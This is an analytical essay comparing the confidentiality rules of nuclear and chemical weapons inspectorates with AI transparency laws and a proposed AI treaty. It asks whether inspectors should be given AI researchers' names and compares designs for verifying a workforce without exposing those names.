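Iran could have taken the question to arbitration. Under INFCIRC/153, each side picks an arbitrator, those two pick a third, and the ruling binds both sides. There is no public record of Iran trying this. One reason may be that a tribunal would have had to decide whether the Board needed to know about Fakhrizadeh, which would have required Iran to discuss what he did.

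### The chemical weapons rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors visit many private chemical plants, so companies had a strong interest in the confidentiality rules. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex has four parts, listed in acts.co.za's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*: general principles, the conduct of staff, protection during inspections, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. Article 15 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which came four years later, has almost the same requirements, except for the part about inspections.

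Under the Annex, a state can make information confidential by marking it so, if the state supplied the information and the information is about that state. The OPCW's Director-General can also treat information as confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to harm the state it concerns or the working of the Convention. Harm to a person is not one of the grounds. The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels: "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected".

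OPCW staff may see only what their jobs require. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read confidential information about it. The Annex also requires staff to store information, as far as verification allows, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant it came from, but no similar provision hides a person's identity.

The need-to-know rule is a much weaker limit on governments. The OPCW routinely gives member states other members' declarations so they can check that everyone is complying. Members promise to handle this information according to its classification. The IAEA's Statute and paragraph 5 contain no such promise by the governments that receive IAEA reports, and Iran asked Grossi to remind those governments of their responsibility.

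If a state alleges a breach, the OPCW's Director-General must promptly start an investigation. He must discipline staff who broke the rules, and in serious cases he can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A separate commission considers disputes involving both a state and the OPCW. The members of the Convention appoint it, so a state can take a complaint about the OPCW to a body other than the OPCW itself. Iran proposed in 2021 that the IAEA set up a similar commission.

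The OPCW has shown that an inspectorate can investigate a leak and publish the result. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. The OPCW commissioned an independent investigation and released the findings in February 2020. The investigators concluded that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. The investigators called them "A" and "B", although one had already spoken publicly under his own name.

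The OPCW model might disappoint Iran on liability. Iran told the IAEA Board in September 2026 that the agency had a "clear Statutory responsibility" for breaches of confidentiality, according to *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from its Permanent Mission in Vienna. Paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 leaves room for such a claim because it provides for the state and the agency to settle claims for damage under international law. The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out a similar claim against the OPCW because its Annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff.

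### What a named person can do

Neither set of rules requires an inspectorate to tell people that their names are in its files, or to ask them before giving those names to governments.

| What the rules provide | State | Company | Named individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to have information classified | Yes | Through its government | None |
| Notice of who will read it | For OPCW staff with clearance | None | None |
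| A right to consent to publication | Usually | None of its own | None |
| A way to dispute a breach | Arbitration (IAEA) or the commission (OPCW) | Through its government | Through his government |

A weapons scientist can't rely on his government to protect him. It may not want to complain that an inspectorate has exposed him, because the complaint could confirm what he does. Any compensation would go to the government, not to him. And if he fears the government itself, as many of the Iraqi interviewees did, he can't expect it to take his side.

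A scientist exposed through inspection records would have trouble suing. The IAEA has immunity in national courts, and only the state and the agency can use the arbitration procedure. The Greek scientist in the OLAF case won compensation because a European court had jurisdiction over the office that had exposed her. People on the UN sanctions list could at least petition for removal, but someone inspectors have named in a confidential report may not know there is anything to contest.

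In 2018 the UN system's management committee adopted general principles on personal data. The principles encourage organisations to be open with people about the data held on them and to let them request corrections, as long as this doesn't frustrate the purpose of holding the data. An inspectorate could easily invoke that exception, since telling a suspected weapons designer about his file would often alert his government.

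If inspectors had to warn everyone they were interested in, a state with a secret programme would learn what the inspectors knew and could coach the witnesses. This is a serious argument against a full right to notice, but it is much weaker once the inspectorate has decided to print a name in a report that the state will read anyway. Warning the person a few days earlier would then reveal little, though the inspectorate might have no safe way to reach him.

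### The 2012 theft

The Parastoo hackers' theft of experts' contact details was a security failure. The agency had not decided to release the details, and no confidentiality rule would have stopped the theft. According to DW, a spokesperson said the agency "deeply regrets" the publication and was investigating.

The IAEA was therefore examining its own mistake. It has not published a full account of how the hackers got in, and there is no public record of anyone compensating the experts. Paragraph 5 would have done little to help them, because it covers what the agency learns while applying a safeguards agreement, not the contact details of outside experts. If the agency had deleted those details when it shut down the server, the hackers could not have taken them from it.

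### The 2016 enrichment plan

On 18 July 2016 the Associated Press described a document that allegedly set out Iran's plans to install advanced centrifuges from 2027, when some limits in the nuclear deal were due to expire. Iran had recently given the IAEA confidential information about its future programme and had demanded in June that the agency protect it. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reported that Iran then asked the IAEA to review how it gave experts access to secret information. The agency replied in a letter, rejecting any suggestion that it was the source.

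Neither side published evidence about who had leaked the plan or whether the document was genuine. An American spokesman said that the IAEA and the six governments that had negotiated the deal with Iran had all reviewed Iran's research and development plan, so the leak could have come from any of them. Paragraph 5 binds the agency, so Iran would have had no claim under the safeguards agreement against a government that leaked the plan. No independent investigation of the leak is publicly known.

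### The IAEA documents that Iran obtained

Norman and Rasmussen (2022) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* that Iranian officials had themselves obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The evidence came from the archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018. In notes on the reports, the officials discussed how to answer the inspectors and wrote that they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods".

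An IAEA document that reached Iranian officials in May 2004 set out what the agency knew about a heavy-water site near Arak and listed 18 questions it planned to ask, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers*. A Middle Eastern intelligence agency opposed to Iran's programme gave the papers to The Wall Street Journal, but a former IAEA official told the newspaper they were authentic. The IAEA and Iran declined to comment.

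Three years later, on 31 May 2025, the IAEA itself told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) noted that these included questions for upcoming inspections, and that the agency did not discuss how Iran had obtained them. Grossi told reporters that the matter dated back "a few years", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. He may have meant the papers described in 2022, but he did not confirm this.

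In the note that the IAEA circulated three days after its report, Iran called the accusation slanderous and demanded that the agency withdraw it. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, but over other matters. The IAEA has not publicly explained how its documents got out or announced that it punished anyone.

This breach could have endangered people who had helped the inspectors. If a question contained a detail that only a few people knew, Iranian officials could have guessed who had disclosed it. Nobody has shown that this happened. Paragraph 5 treats Iran as the party that needs protection, although a witness inside Iran would have needed protection from Iran.

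Iran's success also makes part of its complaint more believable. If Iranian intelligence could obtain the IAEA's confidential papers in 2004, Israeli or American intelligence might have done so too, without help from the agency's leaders. That would be a reason to doubt the IAEA's security in those years, but it is not evidence that another service took scientists' names.

### Grossi's remarks in 2026

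Iran's most recent complaint about disclosure by the agency's head concerned Grossi's 2026 interviews about the effects of the war. He said that Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was still there, "under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble". According to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*, Iran's mission in Vienna said that what he had told interviewers about where its nuclear material was located was an unauthorised disclosure that broke the safeguards agreement and the Statute. The mission warned that the agency might be legally responsible.

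Paragraph 5 applies to the Director General as much as to any inspector. If Grossi had learned from inspections where the uranium was, he would have needed the Board's decision and Iran's agreement to publish even a summary. Iran's case is weak if it rests only on the remarks that IMNA quoted, because they don't identify a site and Grossi could have drawn the same conclusion from satellite images and public reports of the bombing.

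No investigation of the remarks has become public. Under the internal rules, the Director General authorises staff to release information, so an inquiry run by his own staff would have had little independence. Iran could have asked the Board to consider the question, or gone to arbitration. A commission like the OPCW's would have been a simpler way to settle whether Grossi had revealed anything still secret.

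## What AI transparency arrangements ask about people

No inspectorate like the IAEA or the OPCW oversees advanced AI work. There are a few transparency arrangements, which mostly require companies to explain how they manage the risks of their most powerful models. The three American state laws on the subject, in California, New York and Illinois, do not require companies to list their researchers.

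### What the state laws require

All three laws cover developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

| Information about people | State | Who receives it | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of three company contacts | New York, Illinois | A state office | No |
| Names of major owners | New York, Illinois | A state office | Neither law requires it |
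| How the company governs its safety work | All three | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Names of outside auditors | Illinois | The company, the state and the public | Yes, unless redacted |
| A whistleblower's report | California, Illinois | The company or the authorities | No |
| A list of researchers | None | Nobody | No |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its section printed in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to give a state office the names and contact details of three people who can answer official questions. The office will publish a list of developers but must leave out the contacts. A company could name lawyers or policy managers for all three. The entries would then be of little use for finding a leading researcher, as with the accountants' names on a nuclear design questionnaire.

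A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A founder who still does research could be named, but only as an owner. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could perhaps ask for more names without a new law.

Illinois adopted the same two requirements in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also became the first state to require independent audits. The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates the signed Act and may differ from it in details. It requires the auditor to assess whether the company has designated and empowered "senior personnel" to carry out its safety controls. An auditor could probably do this by describing their posts.

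The audit report must also list "the personnel involved in the audit". The next item in the bill concerns their conflicts of interest, so the phrase probably means the auditor's staff, not the company employees they questioned. Illinois would therefore identify an AI company's auditors more clearly than its employees, much as the IAEA has to send governments the names of its inspectors.

The company must publish the report within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As in the OPCW's rules, harm to an individual is not a separate ground for redaction, though a company could try to argue that an employee's safety falls under one of the others.

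### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a way for people to reach it but not to name a contact. Large developers must let staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents report a catastrophic risk anonymously within the company. These employees can also report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority.

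LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report violations of it, but only a narrower group of employees when they warn about catastrophic risks. Legislators removed contractors from the protections while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Members of the public can't obtain a whistleblower's report through a records request. The Attorney General's annual summary must be anonymous and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But the Attorney General may send the reports themselves to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The employee's own safety is not on that list, so the employee's name could reach officials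 far removed from the one who first received it.

Employees who report anonymously may still be identified inside the company. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except for those that accuse them. If only five people knew about a failed test, anyone who reads a report describing it can narrow the author down to those five.

Illinois has a similar internal channel. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there must rely on other laws.

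### European rules and federal commitments

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists obligations common to parts of the EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York: transparency reports, descriptions of models, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. A company can write all of these without identifying its researchers.

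On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and nothing in Mascellino's account suggests that companies must name anyone on these teams. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December. What the auditors learn about staff will presumably depend on their contracts.

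The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, under an executive order of 2 June. It was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in a coalition letter, urged the president to release it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it included questions about companies' staff.

### A proposed agreement between the United States and China

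A treaty that banned some kinds of AI research would require far more information about people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

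Governments would check the research ban through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections and decide unanimously. A technical body under the council would have a division for research controls.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of the agreement for "authoritarian abuse", including "tracking researchers". They suggest that the authorities should have limited powers, be controlled by several countries and work transparently. They also think an unrestricted race to superintelligence carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule.

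These safeguards are meant to protect researchers from abuse by their own government. The main text does not discuss whether a foreign intelligence service might use the records to recruit, threaten or attack someone, although the design makes this a serious concern. The two main rivals would run the agreement and gather their own intelligence to verify it, so each would presumably learn the names of many of the other's researchers.

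If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. They don't propose attacks on people, but campaigns against weapons programmes have included the killing of scientists, so a researcher would have reason to worry about a record that linked them to a suspected violation.

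No government has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### The argument for giving inspectors names

The MIRI proposal and the history of nuclear inspection suggest an argument for naming key researchers:

1. Advanced AI depends on a small number of people.
2. Their movements can reveal a hidden project.
3. Interviews with them can uncover work that monitoring of computer chips would miss.
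4. Inspectors therefore need to know who they are.

### Does advanced AI depend on few people?

Scher and colleagues estimate that "only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. That is a small part of the software industry but a large group to track. At the upper end, it is several times the number of people UNSCOM knew of in Iraq, which was about 3,500. The estimate includes everyone who could contribute, even people whose absence would not stop a project. A list of 20,000 capable people would do little to identify the most important ones unless it gave their roles.

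AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. This could make a few people more important, because a small group directing thousands of AI agents can do work that used to take a large staff. It could also make experts easier to replace, because a less experienced engineer with a strong model could do some of their work. A hidden project might then employ nobody on the inspectors' list.

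If AI could automate AI research, a project would depend more on its chips and on access to a strong model, which a list of people does not cover. The MIRI proposal is meant to stop progress before that point, so its reliance on human experts makes more sense if governments act early. The argument that experts are scarce is already weaker than it was when Scher and colleagues made their estimate in 2025.

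### Do researchers' movements reveal hidden projects?

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. With only the names on earlier papers to go on, he correctly inferred that there was a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin about it.

The same signs would be harder to interpret in AI. Researchers often move to rival companies for better pay, and companies keep results to themselves for commercial reasons. A researcher who stops publishing has most likely taken a job that doesn't allow it. A government that wanted to hide a project could also leave people in their existing jobs and change what they worked on. If AI agents did much of the work, the project would need to move fewer people.

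To notice when people move, inspectors would need an up-to-date record of where each person works. That record would be as useful to an attacker as the employment records UNMOVIC wanted from Iraq.

### Can interviews catch what chip monitoring misses?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations, the most their proposed agreement would allow, would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Inspectors who only counted chips would not see the research that made this possible.

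Inspectors could still catch some forbidden research without interviews. Under the proposal, they would check that approved training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. But this works only once someone has used the new method in a monitored run, whereas a researcher could tell inspectors about it much earlier.

An AI researcher might not want to talk to inspectors. In a freer country he has less to fear than the Iraqi scientists did, but he could lose his job and shares, or be prosecuted for revealing secrets. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover reports to the company and to American authorities but do not mention an international inspectorate, so a treaty would have to extend them.

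Inspectors would still want names, and preferably roles, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20,000 people have the relevant skills, a hidden project employs 200 of them, and one in ten of those 200 would admit it in an interview. If inspectors interview 500 of the 20,000 at random, they will meet about five people from the project and have a 39% chance of hearing at least one admission. If one in a thousand people outside the project would wrongly report a hidden project, the chance of hearing at least one false report is also about 39%.

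Now suppose the inspectors know which 1,000 people lead research, and 50 of these leaders work on the project. If the inspectors interview 500 of the leaders, their chance of hearing an admission rises to about 92%, while the chance of a false report barely changes. The list of leaders makes the interviews far more useful, but it is also the list an attacker would most want.

### Do inspectors need to know who they are?

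Whether inspectors need a list of names depends on what they want to do. Whistleblowers come to them, so they don't need a list beforehand. For interviews, they have to identify the person they meet, and a list of leaders would help them choose. Only tracking people's movements requires a lasting record of names and workplaces, and this use has the least evidence supporting it.

Even if inspectors need a researcher's name, governments may not. The inspectors' need supports letting a few of them identify a researcher when they have a reason to, and there may be ways to check a workforce without circulating names at all.

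### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection fails

The governments of Iraq and Iran ran their own weapons programmes and already knew who worked in them, but most leading AI researchers work for companies. If an AI company had to declare its staff, its government might learn for the first time who does what there, so the declaration itself could expose researchers who fear their own government.

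A company would also worry that a list of its best people and their roles would help competitors hire them, which is usually legal. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to resist personnel declarations and to guard any list they do hand over. But their interests won't always match their employees'. For example, a company might publicise a star researcher who would be safer out of the news.

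An AI researcher may hold one country's passport and work in another for a company based in a third. The IAEA's rules leave it to the inspected state to complain if the agency exposes someone, and it isn't obvious which of these three governments would act for the researcher.

Much AI work is also civilian. A scientist's name on Iraq's list pointed to weapons work that the Security Council was investigating, but an AI researcher may improve a general model that one customer uses to write software and another uses to plan military operations. His name on a list of key researchers would show that he is good at his job but not whether he has done any military work, so an adversary could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

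Nuclear inspectors can limit their attention to people who work with particular materials and equipment. AI inspectors might use access to chips to narrow their search in a similar way, but researchers can develop a new training method on a small number of chips. The MIRI proposal would let someone keep up to 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors who wanted to name everyone capable of forbidden research would have to include academics and hobbyists who had never worked for a large AI company.

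## Naming AI researchers who are already publicly known

Many of the people AI inspectors would most like to identify already sign papers, speak at conferences and describe their jobs online. Someone who wants inspectors to have their names could therefore argue that an official list would put nobody in more danger:

1. The leading AI researchers are publicly known.
2. What is public about them is all an adversary needs.
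3. An official record would add nothing to it.
4. So the marginal exposure, meaning whatever the record adds to what an adversary already knows, is nil.

The argument works well for a famous scientist who gives interviews, but badly for an engineer who guards a company's computers and has never published anything.

### What author lists and profiles reveal

AI companies often publish technical reports about new models, and many credit everyone who worked on the model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of models, has 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. An outside researcher noticed that the initials of the first 43 names spell a hidden message, so the order of those names does not reflect their importance.

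*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026) lists the contributors to another Google model by surname. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad et al., 2025) does the same for two OpenAI models. An adversary could learn from an alphabetical list who worked on a model, but not who led the work.

Some Chinese companies reveal more. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 "core contributors" separately from the rest of the team. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) names 93 people: 24 core contributors, 64 other contributors and five sponsors. It also marks two of the core contributors as project leaders, so readers can identify who ran the project.

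Successive lists from one company can also show who has joined or left. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, puts an asterisk beside the names of people who have left. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included such a list in June, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) included another in September. Two people without an asterisk in June had one by September. The number of credited researchers and engineers whose first names begin with A to H rose from 50 to 83. The lists cover different models, so the increase may include existing staff as well as new hires.

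Some contributors are only partly identified. DeepSeek gives a few first names as initials, and *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that some of its listed names are internal company aliases. An alias makes a person harder for strangers to find, but any current or former colleague could say who it is.

A few companies have begun to sign papers without naming anyone. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company. The dispute over this practice is about who deserves credit for work done by AI, so the practice is not a sign that OpenAI fears for its staff. Other companies still name people. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), on a model by the American company Reflection, puts "Reflection Team" first in its citation but also lists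 the individual contributors.

Conference programmes list each speaker's name, employer and research subject, and show where the speaker will be on a particular day. Professional profiles add job titles, past employers and sometimes the name of a team, but people write these profiles themselves, so some are exaggerated or years out of date.

Many AI researchers are therefore publicly known. But an author list covers only the people a company chose to credit on a model it chose to write about. It leaves out people working on the next model unless they also worked on an earlier one.

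### What usually stays private

Whether public information is enough depends on what the adversary wants. A rival company that wants to hire a good researcher can learn most of what it needs from the person's papers, but a spy who wants to steal a model needs to know who has access to it.

| What an adversary might want to know | Is it usually public? | What an official list with roles could add |
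|---|---|---|
| Name, employer and research field | Yes, for people who publish | Very little |
| Work on a released model | Often, but seldom in detail | What the person did |
| Real seniority | In part | A reliable ranking |
| Work on an unreleased model | Rarely | The assignment |
| Access to model weights or security systems | Rarely | Who has it |
| Staff who do not publish | Rarely | Their names |

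A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission, so companies restrict access to them. Those with access may include engineers who maintain the computers, whose names could be in the middle of a long alphabetical list or on no list.

Job titles are a poor guide to seniority. OpenAI and Anthropic call many technical employees "member of technical staff", whether they joined last month or lead a major project. Publication records aren't reliable either, since some senior people stop publishing when they start managing others.

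An official record of who can copy a model's weights could help an adversary a great deal, even if every name in it is already public. Suppose that 30 of the 3,295 people on a public author list can copy the weights of a company's next model. An adversary that investigated 100 people chosen at random from the list should expect to find about one of the 30, but with the record it could find them all. The 30 is an invented number, and a real adversary would guess better than chance.

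### What an official list adds

An official list can confirm facts that an adversary only suspects. An adversary would trust it more than online profiles, where anyone can write anything, because a company that gives false information to a government may face a penalty. Confirmation is especially useful to an adversary who searches with AI tools. Wen and Li found that these tools produce many false matches, and the adversary could discard many of them by checking each suggested name against the official list.

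Even without a column for rank, the list can also show whom a company considers important, if the government asked for its "key researchers". A company might include a little-known engineer and leave out a well-known scientist who now spends most of her time giving talks, and an outsider would have had trouble making either judgement.

Finally, an official list collects facts that are otherwise scattered. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could refuse to release a man's criminal record to journalists, although much of it might have been in public court files. The court saw a great difference between records that someone could find by searching courthouses around the country and a summary kept in one place. The ruling was about American freedom of information law, but its reasoning applies to researchers too. Their papers, talks and profiles are public, but somebody has to find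 them, match them to the right person and keep the file up to date.

A list containing only public facts, with no roles, would add almost nothing to a published author's exposure, but inspectors could compile it themselves from published reports. They would ask a company for a list mainly to learn something they couldn't find elsewhere, such as who works on an unreleased model, and an adversary would want to learn the same thing.

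One partial exception is that inspectors can test a company's honesty by asking for names they already have, as UNMOVIC did with Iraq. The inspectors would learn something if the company left out a researcher they knew about, and an adversary who obtained the answer might learn very little.

### How cheaply an adversary can compile a file

The Supreme Court's reasoning depended on how much work it took to search the courthouses, and AI has greatly reduced that work. When Li traced interviewed scientists to their publications, each attempt cost less than 50 cents. At that price, an adversary could run one search on each of the Gemini report's 3,295 authors for under $1,650.

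On 12 November 2026 a London court convicted two men of assisting Iranian intelligence. They had spied on journalists at Iran International, a Persian-language television network that Tehran calls a terrorist organisation, among other people. British counterterrorism police said the men had worked from files of this kind, sent from Iran, which contained the targets' photographs, workplaces, cars and the names of their pets. According to Iran International (2026), some of this information had been "gathered with ChatGPT".

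It is less clear who used the chatbot. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that the two men had used ChatGPT themselves and that this became evidence against them at trial. Iran International also has an interest in the case because it employs some of the targets, but its account of the files comes from the police.

The case suggests that an adversary can build a detailed file on a public figure without an official list. A researcher who appears in the media is in much the same position as these journalists, so leaving her name out of an inspection record would not prevent anyone from building one on her.

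But the people who ordered the surveillance did not get everything they wanted from the file. At the start of the trial, prosecutors said the defendants had visited addresses linked to the targets, allegedly laying the groundwork for a violent attack, according to Al-Monitor's *Iranians spied on London-based journalists 'on behalf of' Tehran* (2026). The court convicted one man of carrying out surveillance with intent to commit serious violence. It acquitted a second of a related charge and a third of all charges.

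The journalists also worked in public, so nobody had to discover what they did or why the Iranian government disliked it. A chatbot that can find a photograph of an AI researcher probably can't determine whether he has access to the weights of an unreleased model, because nobody has put that information online. Easy searches therefore weaken the objection that an official list collects scattered facts, but not the objection that it reveals private ones.

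### Removing names can also reveal something

A company that worries about exposure could stop naming its researchers, but people who follow the field may notice and ask what the company is hiding.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, inferred during the Second World War that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. This important result gave him good reason to follow Western journals, but American physicists published no response to it. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Flyorov joined the air force, and at the front he spent his spare time looking for new research on uranium. According to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war, had disappeared.

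In 1941 and 1942 Flyorov wrote about his suspicions to leading scientists and officials, and finally to Stalin. Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, later recalled that these letters were essential to the decision to start a Soviet programme. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him.

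Flyorov's inference from the missing articles was right, but Moscow also had better evidence. The historian David Holloway said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that in October 1941 a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report on how to build a bomb. The Soviets did not act on it at first. German forces were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after information about German work had arrived by another route.

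He inferred from the missing papers that a secret project probably existed. He could not learn from them how the bomb would work, which the British report explained in some detail, or who was doing what, though he could have guessed that some of the people who had stopped publishing were involved.

An adversary could make a more precise guess from modern author lists. Suppose an AI company credits 400 people on one model, then moves 40 of them to a secret project and leaves them off its next report. Another 40 of the 400, none of them on the project, leave for other jobs. An adversary that knew about the project but not who was on it would at first give each of the 400 a 10% chance of being on it. After the second report, 80 names are missing, and each of those people has a 50% chance.

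If the company also marks the people who have left, as DeepSeek does, the adversary can cross them off and identify all 40 members of the secret project. Without those marks, the adversary could do much the same by checking online profiles for new jobs. If the second report had named no one, it would not have helped the adversary identify the 40.

A company that wants to withhold names should therefore withhold everyone's, preferably before it has a secret project to protect. Researchers may resist this because published work helps them find their next job. The company also can't recall every copy of its old reports, so the change would mostly protect new employees and existing employees' new roles.

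### Threats to AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

There is no public evidence that a foreign government has killed or injured a researcher at a leading AI company because of their work. The known threats of violence have come from individuals. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay in their offices after a man previously associated with an anti-AI protest group allegedly threatened to harm its staff. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of the company's chief executive. Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man and alleged that he carried a document with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

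These cases fit the argument that naming adds no risk, at least for executives and other famous people. An attacker who chooses targets for their fame does not need a government's list to identify them. Such a list could still lead him to employees he had never heard of, particularly if it leaked.

Ben Ari (2026), in *Mystery surrounds the death in France*, reports that the Iranian state outlet Press TV blamed Israel's Mossad for the death of an Iranian AI researcher in Nice, while acknowledging that the cause was still under investigation. Press TV dated the death to 28 March 2026, when the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, but the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said it happened in April. The spokesman also linked it to the killings of two other Iranians in France and raised concerns about racism, which would point to a different motive.

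French authorities had not made the circumstances public when Ben Ari wrote, and Press TV gave no details of how the man died. The allegation is unproved. Even if it were true, it would not show that the killers used an official record to find him, because his academic career was public.

No government is confirmed to have attacked AI researchers, which is reassuring for now, but a list of names made today could still exist when the threat has changed. The UN named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh 13 years before his assassination. If governments come to see advanced AI as a decisive weapon, they may treat the people who build it as they have treated nuclear scientists. An inspectorate can reduce this danger by deleting names it no longer needs, though it can't delete copies that others have made.

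A researcher's own government may be a more immediate problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain one of them as leverage over China. Other press reports said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. An employer can impose such limits without an inspector's list, but a government might use one to decide which employees of a private company should no longer travel.

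Recruitment is much more common than violence, and most of it is legal. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had put together a list of the AI researchers he most wanted to hire. He did this without an official record, but it took him months even with Meta's money and contacts, so an accurate ranking was evidently hard to produce from public information. A foreign government with fewer contacts in the industry would gain more from an official record than Meta would.

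In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the computer systems Google uses to train AI models while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. He was not a famous researcher, but his job gave him access to the files. He sought out the Chinese opportunities himself, so nobody needed an official list to find him. A foreign service that wanted to recruit someone like him would have to learn which employees had similar access, and the author list of a model report would not show that.

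## Verifying a workforce without circulating names

A spy would value a record of who can copy a model's weights, but an inspector can check most things about a workforce without seeing anyone's name. Inspectors at an AI company would want to know how many people work there, what they do, whether they move to other projects, and whether they tell the truth about their work.

Inspectors can count people and check their roles without names. They can also follow a person between projects using a permanent staff number, though it stops working when the person changes employer unless the inspectorate issues the numbers itself. In an interview, a name does little to help inspectors confirm that they are talking to the person they asked for, or that this person does the job listed in the records.

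Names are hardest to avoid when an outside source tells inspectors about a particular person. If a whistleblower reports that an engineer has joined a secret project, the inspectors need a way to check whether that engineer is on the company's register.

### Five designs

| Design | What inspectors can verify | What it exposes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by role | The size and make-up of the workforce | Very little about any one person | The company reports false totals |
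| Numbered staff records, read only on site | Roles, and moves within the company | Careers that may identify someone | The company invents or omits records |
| A name list with a trusted third party | Whether a particular person is on the staff | Every name, if the list leaks | Someone steals the list, or its holder refuses to open it |
| Cryptographic commitments | That the register hasn't changed since a set date | Nothing, unless secret values leak | The register was false from the start |
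| Interviews by lot | Whether staff know of a violation | To the employer, who gave an interview | Staff stay silent or are missing from the register |

A company could combine several of these methods. The third party's list creates the most exposure, and commitments can serve most of the same purposes without it.

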